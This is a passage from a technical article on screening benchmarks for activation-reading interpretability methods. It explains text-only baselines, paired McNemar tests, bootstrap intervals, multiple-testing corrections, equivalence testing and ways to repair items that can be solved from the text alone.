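An oracle can pass all of these tests by text inversion, which means recovering the earlier text from the activations. The activations at the end of the shared tokens also depend on the text before them, which differs between the two contexts. In the swimming pool example, an oracle could recover "floor area of 250 m²" from the activations at "No, because it's a" and infer on its own that the length and width are missing.

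One remedy is to give a text reader the full context (u and s) and the same question. On the swimming-pool problem, a capable reader would nearly always notice the missing dimensions, so even a perfect score would not be evidence of anything beyond text recovery. A high score would be stronger evidence on items that the full-context reader cannot answer.

The alternative is to keep the entire text fixed and change the internal state, either by changing the weights, as with the secret-word models that had to give identical replies, or by steering. Jakkli and colleagues steered the target with a vector for the concept "pirate", at strengths from 0 to 1, and asked the oracle questions such as "What is the model thinking about?" At a strength of 0.15, the target's output was almost the same as without steering. A language model that read only this output found no change, but the oracle detected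 the shift. By 0.5 the text had changed completely, and at 1.0 the target produced only a string of fours and the oracle's answers were empty.

This is some of the better evidence that an oracle can report something a text reader misses, although it comes from a single concept and the two outputs were only nearly identical. A stricter version would run the steered model on the unsteered text, so that the wording is identical. It should also include random vectors of the same size, since an oracle might answer "yes" to "Is the model behaving strangely?" after any disturbance. Singh and colleagues found something similar when models reported on their own states.

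Another way to reduce the influence of the text is to subtract it. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* runs a fine-tuned model and its original on the same text and gives the verbalizer only the difference between their activations. Much of what both activations encode about the text should cancel, but some may remain because fine-tuning can change how a model processes particular words. Repeating the test on unrelated prompts would help to distinguish these leftovers from a concept learned in fine-tuning, since the concept should recur across prompts while the leftovers should change with each one. The prompts also have to differ at the token positions being read. In Qwen2.5, the first eleven positions always hold the same standard system prompt, so an agent that read only those positions for 20 prompts would get 20 copies of one description.

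## A procedure for screening a benchmark

A designer who begins by collecting baseline scores may find that none of them bears on the claim the benchmark was meant to support. The procedure therefore starts with the claim:

1. Write down what a good score should show.
2. Choose what the baseline may see, given that claim.
3. Run several text baselines, and the method itself without activations.
4. Give the baselines the same labels, tuning effort, attempts and answer length as the method.
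5. Score a text reader with and without the method on the same items, and test the difference.
6. Find the cues behind any high baseline score.
7. Repair, relabel or drop the affected items.
8. Publish all the scores, and repeat the screening when stronger readers appear.

### What the score should show

Most benchmarks for activation-reading methods support one of four claims.

| Claim | Main comparison | Items that the text alone can solve |
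|---|---|---|
| The activations encode the text | The method with another prompt's activations | Keep them |
| The target model knows a fact | A strong reader with the full prompt, and the method on a model that never learned the fact | Repair or drop them |
| An internal state drives behaviour | The target's behaviour with and without a change to that state | Keep them, but don't count them as evidence about the state |
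| A monitor gains from the method | The same monitor without the method | Keep them in the proportion found in real use |

The currency questions suit the claim that activations encode the text, but not the claim that the target model has recalled a currency.

To show that a state drives behaviour, researchers have to change the state and control for the effects of changing it. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activations of eight models and asked the models whether anything had changed. The controls were sham runs with no alteration, random alterations meant to disrupt the output equally, and a reader who saw only the output. The models' answers had an AUROC of about 0.50, which is chance. A model fine-tuned to report such changes scored close to 1.0, so the test could have detected the ability. Ferrara matched the disruption properly for only one model.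 This matters less for a null result than for a positive one, where it would be a serious weakness because general disruption could explain the result.

### Which baselines to run

Besides the question-only and nearby-text baselines, a designer needs two that receive the full prompt and detect different problems: a prompted language model and a classifier trained on the benchmark's labels.

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, demonstrate this with a similar screening procedure for questions about pictures and videos. They split the test set into five parts, fine-tune a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions and answers in four of them, and test it on the fifth. They repeat this for each part, so every question gets a score from a model that didn't train on it. They then compare these scores with Qwen2-7B's scores before fine-tuning.

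Fine-tuning raised the score without video from 24.7 to 42.7 on VSI-Bench, whose questions about rooms are built from templates. More than half of the counting questions, for example, have the answer 2. On MMMU, which requires a lot of knowledge, fine-tuning made almost no difference (34.2 before, 33.6 after), but a prompted GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the pictures. Someone who tested only the fine-tuned model would have missed the problem with MMMU, and someone who tested only a prompted Qwen2-7B would have missed the one with VSI-Bench.

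For a benchmark of activation-reading methods, the fine-tuned model would get the prompt and the question. Items about the same invented person, or with the same prompt, belong in the same part of the data split, because otherwise the model can learn one answer from another. Brown and colleagues also used a simpler classifier on hand-made features, and its VSI-Bench score fell from 43.0 to 38.8 when they kept all questions about a scene together. Fine-tuning took about 36 minutes on one GPU for 5,130 questions, so computing time is rarely a good reason to skip it.

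The last baseline is the method itself with no activations or, better, with activations from an unrelated prompt.

### Giving the baselines a fair chance

If the method trains on labels, a text baseline should train on them too. For a verbalizer, the closest baseline is a model trained on the same questions and answers but given text instead of activations. Bauer and colleagues tried this only once.

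Tuning effort is often unequal. Ivanova and colleagues tried 50 settings for each type of probe but only a few prompts for GPT-5.2, although they also tuned a decision threshold for the GPT-5.2 readers that gave a confidence score. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tuned their text reader more thoroughly, trying 32 phrasings of the request. A designer should choose the best phrasing on validation items, because choosing it on the test items would inflate the baseline.

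The number of attempts should also match, as the Patchscopes results showed, and so should the scoring rule. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) scored one model's answers to school mathematics problems with two rules for extracting the final answer. Accuracy on the same output was 0.232 with one rule and 0.566 with the other. If the text reader writes longer answers than the verbalizer, a careless rule could easily create a gap of that size between them.

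### Testing the difference on the same items

Suppose a benchmark has 400 items. A reader with only the text gets 248 right (62%), and the same reader with the method's output gets 264 right (66%).

| | Right with the method | Wrong with the method |
|---|---|---|
| Right from the text alone | 226 | 22 |
| Wrong from the text alone | 38 | 114 |

The method gained 38 items and lost 22. McNemar's test uses only these 60 items, since the other 340 can't distinguish the two conditions. If the method made no difference on average, gains and losses would be equally likely, like heads and tails in 60 coin tosses. With b gains and c losses, the test statistic is

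z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = 16 / √60 ≈ 2.07

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the method makes no difference. By convention, a result is significant if p is below 0.05. Here that depends on the version of the test:

| Version of McNemar's test | p-value |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, from the formula above | 0.039 |
| Mid-p, which gives only half weight to the observed result | 0.040 |
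| Exact, from the coin-toss probabilities | 0.052 |
| Continuity-corrected, with 1 subtracted from the difference | 0.053 |

*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends the ordinary or mid-p version of the test. The paper reports false-positive rates for 9,595 scenarios with no real difference. The exact test's rate never exceeded 3.7%, below the nominal 5%, so the exact test misses real differences more often than necessary. The mid-p test's rate never exceeded 5%, while the ordinary test's rate sometimes rose as high as 5.4%.

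Software may make this choice for the user. The Python library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) applies the continuity correction when gains and losses total more than about 25, so its McNemar test would give 0.053 here. Designers should name the version of the test before they see the data. Even then, a result that crosses the threshold in only some versions is weak evidence of a gain.

An unpaired test, which treats the two scores as coming from separate sets of 400 items, gives a p-value of 0.24. Benchmark developers should publish results for each item because others need them to run the paired test.

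### Intervals, groups and repeated runs

A bootstrap interval shows how large the gain might be. The designer draws 400 items at random from the 400, with replacement, computes the gain on that sample, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval, which in this example runs from about 0.2 to 7.8 points. The true gain could therefore plausibly be near zero or twice the observed gain. The same method works for AUROC, to which McNemar's test does not apply.

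Both calculations assume the items are independent. If the 400 items are four questions about each of 100 invented people, the bootstrap should resample people, keeping each person's four questions together. If the gains on questions about the same person have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 3 × 0.3) ≈ 1.38, and the interval becomes −1.2 to 9.2 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas for standard errors that account for both pairing and groups.

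Some of the 60 changes may have nothing to do with the method, because a language model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) checks for this by comparing two samples from the same model. Here the designer would run the text-only reader a second time. If 40 items changed between the two text-only runs, it would be a mistake to present the 38 gained items as examples of what the method reveals.

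The benchmark may also be too small to reliably detect a difference between two predictors. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) explains that the chance of detecting a difference depends on its size, the number of items and how often the predictors agree. If the true gain is 4 points and the predictors differ on 15% of items, the ordinary test has only about a 54% chance of giving a significant result with 400 items. An 80% chance requires about 730 items.

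### Several tasks at once

If we test 20 tasks at the 5% level and none has a real gain, we should still expect about one significant result. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tasks, as Li and colleagues did in their verbalizer experiments. Holm's procedure gives the same protection against false positives but can detect more real gains. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/k for k tasks, the next with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

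Suppose six tasks give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.039, 0.20 and 0.60. With the Bonferroni correction, two tasks pass because their p-values are below 0.05/6 ≈ 0.0083. With Holm's procedure, a third also passes because the third-smallest p-value, 0.012, is below 0.05/4 = 0.0125. The task with a p-value of 0.039 fails both. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) recommends Holm's procedure for identifying the datasets on which two methods differ.

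The correction for multiple testing has to cover every comparison the researchers made, including any they leave out of the paper. Choosing the best of many layers also counts as multiple testing. The simplest solution is to choose the layer on validation items and test only that layer.

### No significant difference is not equivalence

Now suppose the method gained 32 items and lost 28. The net gain is one point and the p-value is 0.61. A small benchmark can produce this result even when the method helps, so the result doesn't show that the method adds nothing.

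*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes a better approach. Before seeing the data, the researcher chooses a margin m, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out both a gain and a loss larger than m, which is the same as checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely between −m and m. In this example, the interval is −2.2 to 4.2 points, which establishes equivalence within 5 points but not within 2. In the original example, it is 0.8 to 7.2 points, which doesn't establish equivalence even within 5.

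Singh gives a formula for the number of items needed. If p_d is the share of items on which the predictors differ in correctness and the true difference is zero, then

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · p_d / m²

With p_d = 0.15, a margin of 5 points requires 514 items and a margin of 2 requires 3,212. These figures use 1.282 in place of 0.842 because both one-sided tests have to succeed. Using 0.842 would give 371 and 2,319 items, which is too few: each test would have an 80% chance of succeeding, but the chance of both succeeding would be only about 60%. Many interpretability benchmarks have far fewer items than required, so they can rule out only large gains.

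Equivalence also applies only to the measured quantity. Ferrara's test bounded any advantage in the models' reports below 0.15 percentage points of AUROC. But one model's stated confidence separated altered runs from sham runs with an AUROC of 0.647, even though its yes-or-no answer never changed.

### Finding and repairing the cue

If the text score is high, the designer next uses the methods for locating cues. Brown and colleagues' simpler classifier is useful because it shows how much it relies on each feature. For questions about object size in VSI-Bench, it relied almost entirely on the average size for that type of object. Dishwashers, for example, hardly vary in size, so the designer could drop them or look for ones of more unusual size. To check whether a suspected cue was responsible for the high score, the designer changes it and reruns the baseline.

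Repairing a task is better than deleting it, and sometimes a new question is enough. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a test in which the target model saw about 30 multiple-choice questions, each with a black square beside one option. The autoencoder's description had to reveal whether the squares marked the correct answers, but a reader could work that out from the text. Bazzani and Mossing kept the squares but marked the correct option in 30 questions and a wrong one in the last. They then asked whether the wrong mark had caused the target's error, and got the label by removing the mark and checking whether the target's answer changed. The text no longer contains the answer, though a good reader may still guess which questions the target would get wrong even without the mark.

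If the designer has to drop items, removing the same number at random serves as a control. Brown and colleagues used hand-written rules to remove 54% of VSI-Bench. For a model fine-tuned on similar questions, the score without video fell from 44.7 to 32.0 and the score with video fell from 57.1 to 48.7. The gap widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while random removal left it at 12.4 on average. The rules also changed what the benchmark covers, because they removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. Removing items can also create new cues, so the designer needs to rerun the baselines on the repaired benchmark.

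### When text-solvable items are worth keeping

Items that can be solved from the text alone are still useful for checking that a method works at all. Ivanova and colleagues give the example of counting how often "strawberry" appears in a chain of thought. Any reader of the text can do this, but an activation oracle that can't is unlikely to be reliable on harder questions. Only failure is informative on these items, so they belong in a separate score.

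They can also show whether information about the prompt is still present at a given layer. The designer asks the same questions at each layer and uses the full-text reader's score as the ceiling. If a verbalizer's score falls from 90% at layer 10 to 60% at layer 30, the information has become harder for that verbalizer to extract. It may still be present, so a probe trained separately at each layer is a useful second test.

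A third use is to check a method's output for false statements. Bazzani and Mossing had a language model compare autoencoder descriptions with the text and reward true claims during a short final phase of training. The descriptions became substantially more accurate, and scores on most other tests hardly changed. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Vague descriptions would do well on a benchmark that scores only accuracy about the text, so it should score specificity too.

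### Reporting the scores and repeating the screening

A report should name the text readers and their prompts, and give every baseline score, the gains and losses, and the results for each item. Gains and losses can cancel out in the net difference. Singh found identical accuracy in 145 of 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, but in 128 of those 145, the two models got different items right.

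The reader's name and version matter because a stronger reader can change the verdict. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every phrasing of the questions, it did better with autoencoder descriptions of a few of its own activations than with the text. A benchmark screened only with Qwen3-8B would therefore seem to require activations. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen from the text alone. The descriptions helped Qwen report information it otherwise could not, even though that information was in the text.

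### The borrowed techniques compared

No single technique is enough. Even Brown and colleagues' two text-only classifiers selected largely different questions for removal.

| Technique | What it detects | What it misses | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-only baseline | Answers that the wording gives away | Cues in the prompt, or in the combination of prompt and question | Verbalizer benchmarks with written questions |
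| Language model with the full prompt | Answers that follow by reasoning or general knowledge | Patterns specific to the dataset | Claims that a method finds more than the text contains |
| Text classifier trained on the labels | Regularities in wording, length or format | Answers that require knowledge it never learned | Probe benchmarks with hundreds of labels or more |
| Control task with random labels | Probes that memorize | Cues in the text | Probes on words or names that recur |
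| Adversarial filtering | Items that a particular reader can solve | Cues that this reader can't use, and wrong labels | Large benchmarks with labels from the target's weights or behaviour |
| Word counts by label | Single words that predict a label | Rare words and combinations of cues | Large datasets in which no word should predict the label |
| Contrast sets and misleading items | Reliance on a suspected cue or on unchanged wording | Cues that the edits don't test | Benchmarks small enough to edit by hand |
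| Identical text with a different internal state | Methods that use only the text | Methods that react to any disturbance | Secrets, planted facts and steering |
| Uplift test | Tools that add nothing to the transcript | Information that a better agent could have used | Auditing agents and monitors |
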